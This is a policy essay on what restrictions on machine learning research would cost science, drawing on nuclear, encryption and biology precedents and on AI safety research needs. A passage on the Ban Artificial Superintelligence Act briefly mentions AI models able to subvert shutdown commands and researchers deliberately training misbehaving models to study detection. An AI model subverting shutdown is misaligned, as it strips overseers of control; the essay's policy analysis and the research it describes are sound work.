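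Many papers that count as machine learning use methods that nobody proposes to restrict. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched titles and abstracts for 255 techniques and found them in 4.9 million papers published since 1990. The most common technique was logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, which appeared in 11 per cent of them. Deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading AI systems, appeared by name in only 4 per cent. But since about 2015 deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every broad area of science, and since 2022 large language models have grown fastest. A restriction on new methods would therefore affect more of science now than it would have ten years ago.

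The number of papers is also a poor guide to their value. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works and found that research using AI clustered in a few topics close to computer science. They thought other researchers cited it more often than it deserved. In most fields outside computer science and some physical sciences, journals also retracted it more often than other research. A restriction that prevented a tenth of these papers might therefore not reduce useful findings by the same proportion.

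### Methods that science shares with leading AI systems

An exemption for scientific applications protects the tools scientists already have but does less for future ones, because many of those begin as general methods. One example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. German and American researchers used it to build GPhyT, which simulates physical systems and does up to 29 times better than specialised models. Another physics model, PhysiX, first learned from ordinary video and then applied what it had learned to simulations. In China, researchers have used Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta, to plan a chemistry robot's experiments.

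If governments had banned research on general training methods in 2016, they might have prevented or delayed the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and the scientific models built on it. A ban now would leave the transformer in use, but scientists would lose whatever general method would have come next. Since they tend to use older models, they might not feel most of the loss for three to six years. By then it would be hard to trace the loss to the ban, because nobody would know what the missing method was.

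Bigger general models are not always better for science. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million weights, outperformed one with 40 billion. In fields like genomics, specialists might keep making progress for years with existing methods and better data.

Limits on computing would probably do less damage to other sciences than limits on machine learning research. By a common rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each unit of training data. A model with a billion weights would need about 1.7 trillion units of data to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require approval. That is about 50 times the data used to train ChemDFM, a Chinese language model for chemistry. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, calculate that the largest cluster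 it would leave unmonitored could reach 10^22 operations in about a week. Most scientific groups could therefore train the kind of model they use now without approval.

Scientists would lose new general models. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two language models that anyone can download, took about four and five times as much computation as the treaty's upper limit. Scientists could keep running models like these, but nobody could lawfully train a successor on that scale.

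The treaty's research limits also extend beyond machine learning to the design of more efficient AI chips, and many scientific supercomputers use the same kind of chip. Scher and colleagues would also let the international body restrict other routes to superintelligence if they looked promising, and they give connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, as an example. Neuroscientists do this mapping mainly to understand the brain and its diseases, so restricting it could seriously hinder a field that most people would not think of as AI.

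### Foreign researchers and work abroad

A rule based on nationality would affect a large share of AI researchers in the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Georgetown University estimate that about 70 per cent of the country's leading AI researchers in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). People born abroad also earn most American doctorates in computer science, according to the Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration*, though its figures are several years old.

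These shares overstate how many people the current export rules could exclude. Many senior researchers born abroad are probably permanent residents or citizens, whom the deemed export rule does not cover. Students and recent arrivals are much more likely to be covered. Companies can share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. Each licence application is for one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide.

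A restriction can also change who comes to the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the United States was still good at keeping top Chinese AI researchers who already worked there, but it saw signs, in limited data, that more top researchers were choosing to stay in China. These findings predate the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Just Security notes press reports that officials had also considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Such reports might deter a student from doing a doctorate in the United States even if no rule follows.

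Researchers who stay abroad also make rediscovery there more likely. In machine learning, quick rediscovery has already happened at home. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Later that year two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was pointless.

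Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers should ask what would happen if the whole field held back, rather than excuse publication by saying that someone else will publish anyway. This is a fair reply to the students, since a delay that one company cannot achieve alone might work if everyone joined. But it is a weaker defence of a rule that binds only one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect another country would catch up in perhaps two years.

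Some conclude that a halt to machine learning research must be worldwide. A worldwide halt would be more effective, but it would also burden researchers in more countries. When the United States refused to export radioisotopes, foreign biologists could eventually buy them from Britain. Under a worldwide ban on a training method, no other country could lawfully supply it.

### Safety and security research

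A ban might obstruct some researchers who are trying to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues want a long halt partly to give such researchers time. Whether the researchers could use that time well depends on what they need for their work.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most AI safety research does not need the latest models. It used a language model to score 477 papers and posts on AI safety. Only 13, or 2.7 per cent, needed one of the most capable models of the time for their main result. Stronger models helped with another 32.9 per cent but were not essential. The remaining 64.4 per cent used weaker models or none.

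None of the 43 theoretical papers needed the most capable models, and almost none of the research on how models work internally did. Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour, or try to supervise models they do not trust, relied on stronger models more often. So did the most cited papers, although only 7.3 per cent of those depended on the most capable models. A language model judged what each paper needed, so small differences between scores mean little, but the share of papers that depended on the latest models is low enough that it would remain small even with considerable error in the scores.

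A cap on training would therefore leave most safety research possible, at least at first. That research might become less useful if companies or governments outside the cap built more capable models that safety researchers could not examine. The share of contributions that needed no more than weaker models fell from 88 per cent before 2023 to 61 per cent in 2023, perhaps because researchers had started to work with capable chatbots. If training had been halted ten years ago, they would not have had those chatbots to study.

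A ban on publishing model weights would do much more harm. Of the 330 safety papers whose models the author could identify, 90 per cent used models with downloadable weights, either alone or alongside closed ones. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) sorted the uses of language models in research into eight kinds and found that five were possible only with the weights. Two more, adapting a model to a task and examining how it works inside, mostly needed them. Without weights, researchers could do little more than send the model questions and study its answers, and if the developer withdrew a model, nobody could repeat their experiments on it.

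The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could also hinder safety research. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to learn how to detect and correct the behaviour. They would presumably need permission to keep such a model, but the summary does not mention any.

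But openness does not always help defenders. A programmer can often fix a published software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, because some kinds of misuse may have no quick or easy fix. They think publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it themselves. For such results, restricting publication might be justified even if it delays some security research.

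### Research that companies already keep secret

A ban on publication does less harm where researchers were not going to publish anyway. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but nobody seems to have counted how many. The closest available figures are for models. Of the 1,629 foundation models that Trišović and colleagues catalogued, developers let anyone download the weights of 48 per cent, gave restricted access to 8.6 per cent and did not release 26 per cent. The team could not determine whether most of the rest had been released.

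The 26 per cent figure covers universities and other developers as well as companies. It may overstate how much knowledge they withheld, since a developer can describe a method in a paper without releasing the model, or understate it, since a company can release the weights without explaining how it trained them. Miller and colleagues note that many downloadable models come without the training code or an adequate account of the training data.

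A government ban on publishing a method takes nothing from open research if a company would have kept the method secret anyway. Publication bans would therefore mainly affect universities. Miller and colleagues found that academics contributed to nearly 90 per cent of the papers that used model weights, though academics also publish more than companies do. Universities and government laboratories also build most of the AI models designed for science, according to Stanford HAI.

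A ban on research would do more harm than a ban on publishing it. A company that keeps a training method secret still uses it, and scientists benefit from the resulting model. Under a research ban, they would lose the model too. Companies also publish some of their most useful safety work. In the LessWrong analysis, leading AI companies contributed to 36 per cent of the safety papers with known affiliations and to 52 per cent of the most cited ones. A broad rule on publication could stop companies from sharing research they now choose to release.

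### A worked illustration

The patent studies allow a rough estimate of the possible loss. The main estimate for American inventions under secrecy orders is a 40 per cent fall in follow-on work. If work that builds on restricted methods fell by the same proportion, a field would lose 2 per cent of its follow-on work if 5 per cent of that work built on such methods, 8 per cent if 20 per cent did, and 20 per cent if 50 per cent did.

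The table also shows the results for falls of 24, 55 and 90 per cent. The first two are the lowest and highest estimates from the same patent study. The third matches the mildest outcome in Scher's speculative estimate of how far a ban would cut work on the most capable models.

| Share that builds on restricted methods | Loss if that part falls by 24% | By 40% | By 55% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
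| 5% | 1.2% | 2% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 12% | 20% | 27.5% | 45% |

A share of 5 per cent is close to the proportion of papers in the physical sciences that involve AI. It is too high if most of those papers use old methods that would stay legal. If the share were instead 1.5 per cent, the proportion of all papers that adopted a foundation model, the loss would be only 0.6 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is too low if many scientists depend on machine learning indirectly. A biologist who looks up a protein's shape predicted by Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold may never mention machine learning in her abstract. The number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences also grew by 26 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would double in three years.

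Twenty per cent is close to the share of computer science papers that adopted a foundation model in 2024, which was 19 per cent. The 20 per cent figure may be too high, because many of those researchers used older models that they could keep using under a ban on new methods. It may also be too low, because computer scientists build on new training methods and chip designs without adopting a model.

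The evidence does not support a share as high as 50 per cent for any field outside machine learning. Even in linguistics, only 38 per cent of papers adopted a foundation model, and most of those would probably count as permitted applications. For research on how to train general-purpose models, 50 per cent is probably too low, since nearly all follow-on work would use restricted methods. But the restriction would be meant to stop that work, so its supporters would not count the loss as a spillover.

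The 40 per cent figure may also be too high or too low. It comes mostly from military inventions, and it does not count the useful work that inventors may have done instead. Machine learning researchers might switch to permitted methods more easily than an engineer could replace a secret radar part. But the government and some inventors can still use an invention under a secrecy order, while a research ban would stop everyone.

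The calculation also assumes that lawful research continues as before, but the effects of the encryption rules suggest that some of it might not. Even slight caution across the rest of a field could add substantially to the direct loss. In the field where 20 per cent of the work builds on restricted methods, if caution reduced the other 80 per cent by just 5 per cent, the total loss of follow-on work would rise from 8 to 12 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented for the example, since nobody has measured this effect.

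Finally, the calculation treats all follow-on work as equally valuable. Trišović and colleagues report that papers using larger models tend to appear in more prominent journals and receive more citations. If those papers are more valuable, a restriction that mostly affected large models would do more harm to research than the percentages suggest. But well-funded groups can afford both larger models and better research, so the larger models may not explain the difference.

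### The argument for accepting the cost

Those who favour restrictions reply that careful rules would keep most of these losses small. Scher and colleagues would exempt research on particular applications, let people keep using existing models, and have the international body answer researchers' questions about what was allowed. Such answers would be an improvement on 1977, when the NSA refused to tell Hellman which topics to avoid.

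The same proposal has two features that could weaken this protection. The body could change the definition of restricted research, so a doctoral student might find in her third year that her subject had become restricted. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They hope to make dangerous research socially unacceptable. This might deter people who would otherwise build superintelligence, but social disapproval is hard to confine to them and could also discourage people in neighbouring fields.

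Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the danger. They acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI abilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also lists slower benefits from AI among the disadvantages of a halt. But Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and they think no government should accept a risk that large. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpasses humans at every task.

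The argument for a halt is strong if its premises are right. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Losing 2 or even 20 per cent of the follow-on work in some fields probably wouldn't outweigh that, although slower medical research would also lead to deaths.

The case for a restriction therefore depends largely on whether the risk is that high and whether the restriction would reduce it. Someone who thinks the risk is closer to one in a million, or who expects a secret programme to defeat the halt, could reasonably reject even a small loss to science. The historical cases cannot show how dangerous superintelligence would be. They are more useful to people who have already decided that some restriction is necessary, because two rules that reduce the danger equally can differ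 greatly in how much they damage other research.

### Rules that would cost less

Governments could reduce the damage by keeping research open by default and restricting only specific areas. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, calls this approach "smart openness". It resembles Reagan's 1985 directive, and it would work only if researchers could tell which research was restricted. Officials could publish a list of restricted methods with worked examples, and answer questions by a fixed deadline. They could also let researchers proceed if no answer came by then, so that a slow office could not stop lawful work.

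Researchers can also publish some parts of their work and hold back others. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish basic findings, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Holding back only the tools and the trained model would hinder people with little skill while letting other scientists discuss the idea. It would not stop a well-equipped laboratory from rebuilding the model, and it would inconvenience scientists in other fields, who often need the model more than the theory behind it.

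Companies could give different people different levels of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models with downloadable weights in tiers, so that developers don't have to choose between full release and none. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, consider giving outside safety researchers the minimum access they need through the company's systems. This would suit researchers who test a model's behaviour. Those who want to change the model or examine it closely would need far more access than companies usually allow, and companies have commercial reasons to refuse. A government that restricted weights could require companies to give approved university groups that access.

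Just Security recommends screening foreign researchers according to what they can access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists. People who test whether unreleased models could help with weapons or cyberattacks would also answer questions about their contacts with certain foreign countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. This would exclude far fewer people than a ban by nationality, but it would still burden universities, which have a constant turnover of students and less money for security staff than AI companies.

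A restriction could also expire unless officials made a new case for it. Expiry dates have not been enough in the past, since American patent secrecy orders need renewing every year and the number in force still keeps growing. An independent panel with security clearances could review each renewal and check whether foreign groups had already published the same result. When a restriction ended, officials would also need to tell the people who had adapted their work to it, because engineers kept export-grade keys in their software for 15 years after they stopped needing them.

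## Where the nuclear and cryptography precedents fail as guides

Both supporters and opponents of restrictions on machine learning cite the history of nuclear and cryptography research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works disagree even about secrecy. One found that Szilard's campaign to stop physicists publishing had limited or ambiguous success. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that the key ideas behind a powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. A third argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

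*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that nuclear weapons and AI differ more than they resemble each other. Hatz answers that the comparison can still be useful because it gives people concepts to argue with, warns them about policies that failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That defence is fair for someone designing a policy, but anyone using a precedent to predict what harm a restriction would do, or whether it would work, needs the two cases to share whatever caused the earlier result.

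In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear controls. If it is nearly harmless, he would leave most decisions to private bodies, as governments did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

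### Secrecy and prohibition

Nuclear secrecy mostly moved research into closed laboratories rather than stopping it, and governments often paid for more of it. Centrifuges and laser fusion advanced a long way in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by contrast, would end the research it prohibited in every country that joined.

A ban would therefore do more harm to research than the nuclear cases suggest. When the Atomic Energy Commission relaxed its rules in 1955, it had thousands of finished reports to release. After a ban, there would be no such reports, and researchers would have to resume where they had stopped, probably without some of their most experienced colleagues. A ban would offset part of this loss by freeing people and money for other subjects, which secret programmes did not do.

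It is harder to say whether a ban would work better than secrecy did. Soviet spies and Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, both copied from programmes that were making progress. If every country obeyed a ban, there would be much less to steal. But secret programmes gave experts a lawful and well-paid way to continue their work. Under a ban, those who wanted to continue would have to break the law or move to a country outside the treaty. In the 1990s governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research because they saw a similar danger.

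If a government classified machine learning research instead of banning it, the nuclear cases would be a closer guide to the harm to open research. But classification only keeps knowledge from rivals. A company or agency that continued the work in secret could still cause an accident, and fewer outsiders could spot its mistakes.

Classification would also be harder to introduce than the nuclear precedent suggests. Mark and Scher find that no existing American law would let an agency classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass one. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for new models more readily than an outright ban. The system would need safeguards that the encryption rules lacked, such as court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal of a license. In a 2010 case about help for terrorist groups, the Supreme Court allowed a restriction on speech without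 proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this ruling would help a government defend licensing, but they are much less confident about orders that forbid researchers to publish.

### Uranium and chips

The nuclear record makes restricting information look more effective than it would be alone, because a country that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. The scarcity of these materials explains at least as well as secrecy does why only nine countries have nuclear weapons and why there are no widely reported cases of a private group owning one. Mark and Scher offer both facts as possible indirect evidence that nuclear secrecy worked.

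Supporters of restrictions often reply that advanced chips could be controlled as uranium is, and the comparison has some merit. Klyman and Piliero note that training a leading model requires a finite physical input, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, adds that inspectors can find and observe the large clusters companies use for training. One of the works Hatz reviewed argues that a treaty on AI might be no harder to verify than past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips.

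The nuclear comparison also fails in other ways. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Unlike a bomb, a trained model's weights can be copied and spread without limit. Physics also limits how little uranium a bomb can use. Better designs have reduced the amount, but much more slowly than better methods reduce the computing a model needs.

American controls on chip exports give some direct evidence. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Companies may also get around the controls. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the American official Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot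 had accessed restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, arguing that the controls may have hastened China's progress by forcing its companies to become self-sufficient. They report that on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are weak evidence for their claim, because customers choose models partly on price and nobody knows how quickly Chinese companies would have advanced if they could have bought every chip they wanted.

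Chip controls can probably slow the largest training projects, and they give governments more leverage than controls on information alone would. They do little to limit the use of a model that someone has already released. They would also hinder other fields more than uranium controls did. Few scientists outside nuclear research need enriched uranium, while biologists, climate scientists and many others use the same chips as AI companies.

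### Secrets that officials could list

Nuclear officials could list much of what they wanted to protect as particular measurements, materials and designs, and a trained reviewer could usually recognise these in a paper. In 1960 the Americans needed only two pages to show the Dutch which parts of centrifuge research were secret.

Dangerous and harmless machine learning have much more in common than dangerous and harmless nuclear research do. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Because the same methods serve both purposes, a broad restriction would stop a great deal of harmless work, and a narrow one would miss dangerous work. A restriction would therefore stop more harmless work and less dangerous work than the nuclear cases suggest.

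But Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but some countries reprocess used reactor fuel to make more fuel. Robichaud notes that the main nuclear treaty allows peaceful enrichment and reprocessing, so a government can obey it and still come very close to building a bomb. Congress also failed in 1946 to find a workable line between basic nuclear science and weapons technology.

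The more important difference is that nuclear inspectors can tell from a uranium sample roughly how close a country is to making weapons material, because weapons need much higher enrichment than most reactors do. The draft treaty tries to do something similar by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The count is easy to state, but it could be the same for a weather model and a general-purpose model. Robichaud adds that nuclear inspectors can do their job because experts agree about which activities are dangerous. AI experts do not agree on this, and many worry about civilian systems as much as military ones.

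### Encryption and the fear of accidents

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Banks, hospitals and online shops came to need it, and in a 1996 report the National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Vermeer regards that report as the beginning of the end for the controls on cryptography. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption to hide their messages, but nobody feared that a good cipher would cause a disaster by accident.

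Some opponents of the encryption controls recognise the difference. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls buying a free operating system on CD in Sri Lanka about 25 years ago, which came with a T-shirt printed with the full source code of a cipher. The American rules would have treated the cipher as a weapon if an American had written it. Weeraman thinks those rules did more harm than good and sees the same reflex in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. But Weeraman also writes that people now worry about hacking, biology and models that do things nobody asked for, and that "not all of the worry is theatre".

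The widespread view that the encryption controls were a mistake depends heavily on encryption being good for the public, so it is weak evidence about whether governments should restrict a technology that might do great harm. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the supporters of a halt believe, the encryption case makes a restriction look less worthwhile than it would be. Part of the argument against the encryption controls still applies, however. The security experts who objected to the June order said that it had taken good tools away from defenders, much as the export rules left many people with weak keys.

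In another respect, the encryption case makes restrictions on AI look more useful than they would be. The encryption controls had some value even though many people evaded them, because each message that stayed readable might be useful to an intelligence agency. A partial restriction would achieve much less against a danger that a single developer could cause. If ninety companies in a hundred stopped, the other ten might still cause an accident. Any delay would be more valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but the encryption controls offer no example of that.

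The nuclear precedent may lead people to overestimate how readily governments would agree to strict controls on AI before a disaster, even though it might seem a better match because people feared nuclear weapons for their destructive power. Vermeer points out that governments could describe nuclear war in concrete detail and had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He finds accounts of an AI catastrophe less detailed and less useful for policy.

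### Companies and universities

The American government could control early reactor research because it owned the fuel. It has no similar means of controlling machine learning research. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. AI companies have also moved into cryptography. Grossman (2026) reported in *Breaking crypto* that in the week of 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a paper on breaking encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

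The older cases probably overstate how much important university research a publication ban would suppress. In the 1970s, Stanford and MIT were producing the most important public work on ciphers, so a rule that stopped them from publishing would have suppressed much of the open research in the field. Today, companies do much of the leading research on general-purpose AI models and already keep many of their methods secret.

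Restricting AI could cost the economy much more than past controls did. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest technology companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Commercial pressure did a lot to end the encryption rules when much less money was at stake, so a government that restricted AI would face stronger pressure to lift the restrictions.

A few companies train most of the largest models, which would make the industry easier to supervise in some ways. Mark and Scher also think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic research. But the methods that officials used on professors would not all work on companies. The NSA's voluntary review depended on academics submitting papers they wanted to publish, while a company can use a new method for years without describing it to anyone.

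Export rules based on nationality would be especially disruptive to AI research. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that people born abroad make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading AI laboratories. Even with the exceptions for citizens and permanent residents, a company could lose a significant part of its research team at once. Most of the cryptographers of the 1970s could have continued working at their universities under such rules.

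### How quickly results spread

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in how fast it spreads. The Dutch spent six years building a separator that worked on the same principle as the American one, but anyone with suitable equipment can download a released AI model and start using it the same day. A company can also use distillation to copy some of a rival model's abilities without seeing its weights. Just Security notes that the spread of Chinese models with downloadable weights is far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

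The June order is a recent example, though people have read too much into it. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on a Chinese one. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both releases as responses to the order. The order may have prompted the announcements, but it cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because training a leading model takes much longer than a day. The episode is better evidence that customers already had alternatives. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that these alternatives made the order hard to sustain.

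AI may also make rediscovery faster. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret when relatively few people outside government were looking for new ways to break ciphers. Grossman recalls that AI never used to come up as a threat at conferences about quantum computers and encryption. If AI systems can now help break new ciphers, groups that use them will probably find withheld results sooner than the academics of the 1980s did. A ban on more capable models would slow this somewhat, but researchers could keep using models they had already downloaded.

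Regulators would have trouble keeping up with AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep rewriting its laser fusion rules, and that field moved far more slowly. Mark and Scher describe the usual American process for a major rule, in which a White House office can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. Those steps can take about seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process.

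This suggests that the delays under nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls overstate how long a restriction on machine learning would remain effective. But a short delay could matter more in machine learning because the field moves faster. A year's lead meant little for most reactor measurements in the 1950s, whereas a year-old model may be well behind the best. For the same reason, each year of a ban could do more harm to other sciences than a year of nuclear secrecy did.

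### Whether controls on knowledge always fail

Many commentators conclude from the encryption controls of the 1990s that export controls on software and knowledge don't work. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, a blog post from an association of security and audit professionals, argues that "you can’t create export controls on mathematics" because researchers publish and competitors rebuild what they need. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, uses the encryption rules as a cautionary tale about controls on open-source AI. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) makes the more careful claim that controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods.

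The encryption rules partly succeeded, though they failed to keep strong ciphers from people determined to have them. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000 that attempts to control research and publication had been "a dramatic failure", but that the export rules had been "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", both abroad and in the United States. Both had criticised the controls, so they had little reason to exaggerate this success. Vermeer agrees that the rules very likely limited the spread of strong encryption.

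Diffie and Landau also explain why this helped the intelligence agencies. A machine that intercepts messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. When few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out and was worth recording. If many people had used it, even with weak keys, the agencies would have had to store far more than they could handle. The rules could therefore protect some intelligence gathering just by keeping encryption rare.

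Diffie and Landau may overstate how much the rules delayed the adoption of encryption. They acknowledge that encryption was also hard to build into communication systems, and that customers gained little from it until nearly everyone had it. Some of the delay would have happened anyway. Still, the history does not support the claim that controls on software achieve nothing.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a dangerous technology spreading less than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study he had received the month before named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. Four of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa, eventually did, though South Africa later gave up its weapons. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any.

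Secrecy only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Robichaud writes that knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly, and that most countries that could have built one decided not to. He attributes their restraint to American and Soviet protection for allies, export controls on nuclear equipment, the threat of sanctions or attack and, perhaps most of all, a shared belief that countries should not acquire the bomb. The nonproliferation system also took about three decades to become strong, and governments might not have that long with AI.

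Governments would also find it harder to give up advanced AI than nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons gives up very little in ordinary life, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it use nuclear power. Robichaud accepts that AI has widespread civilian uses and promises enormous benefits, so a government that gave up advanced AI might be giving up economic growth and better medicine. Fewer governments would therefore probably choose restraint than the nuclear record suggests, unless an agreement let them share the benefits of AI without developing the most dangerous systems.

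Whether past successes are relevant depends on whom a restriction is meant to stop. The encryption rules worked best on ordinary customers, who used whatever came with their computers. A restriction on released models might also keep dangerous tools from people with little skill, though probably for a shorter time. The rules were least effective against governments and skilled programmers, who most resemble the groups that might try to build superintelligence. Unlike the programmers of the 1990s, however, those groups would need a great many chips, so a halt to the largest training projects would be more likely to succeed than a ban on spreading a method.

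### Research pauses in biology

Biologists have several times paused research they thought might be dangerous, which is in some ways a closer match. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. Laboratories everywhere complied, according to a later account by Paul Berg, one of the organisers, cited by Vermeer. In February 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules.

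The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research stopped certain experiments instead of keeping them secret. The scientists were worried about accidents and raised the alarm themselves, as many AI researchers have done. But they were a small group pausing a narrow set of experiments, and they could reduce the danger with better laboratories and weaker strains of bacteria. Machine learning has far more researchers and much more money at stake, and its experts do not agree about the danger.

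Later pauses had mixed results. In January 2012 influenza researchers stopped experiments that might make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to wait 60 days but waited about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the American government stopped funding some similar research. A funding pause works on scientists who depend on public grants but would have little effect on large AI companies.

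Scientists also called for a pause on editing the genes of human embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it anyway. A court sent him to prison for three years. Vermeer calls the case a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

A secret government programme is an even greater problem for a ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of his comparison and treats genetic engineering as a civilian technology. This omission makes biology look like a more encouraging precedent than it is for a ban on AI, which has obvious military uses.

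An open letter in 2023 called for a voluntary pause on AI, but Vermeer notes that even many of its signers ignored it. He concludes that a pause is unlikely to work unless people first agree about the risks, though he thinks a serious accident could change that.

The biology cases are better than the nuclear ones for judging whether scientists will agree to stop. But they are a poor guide to the losses a long halt would cause, because the pauses that scientists and funders followed covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted at most about three years.
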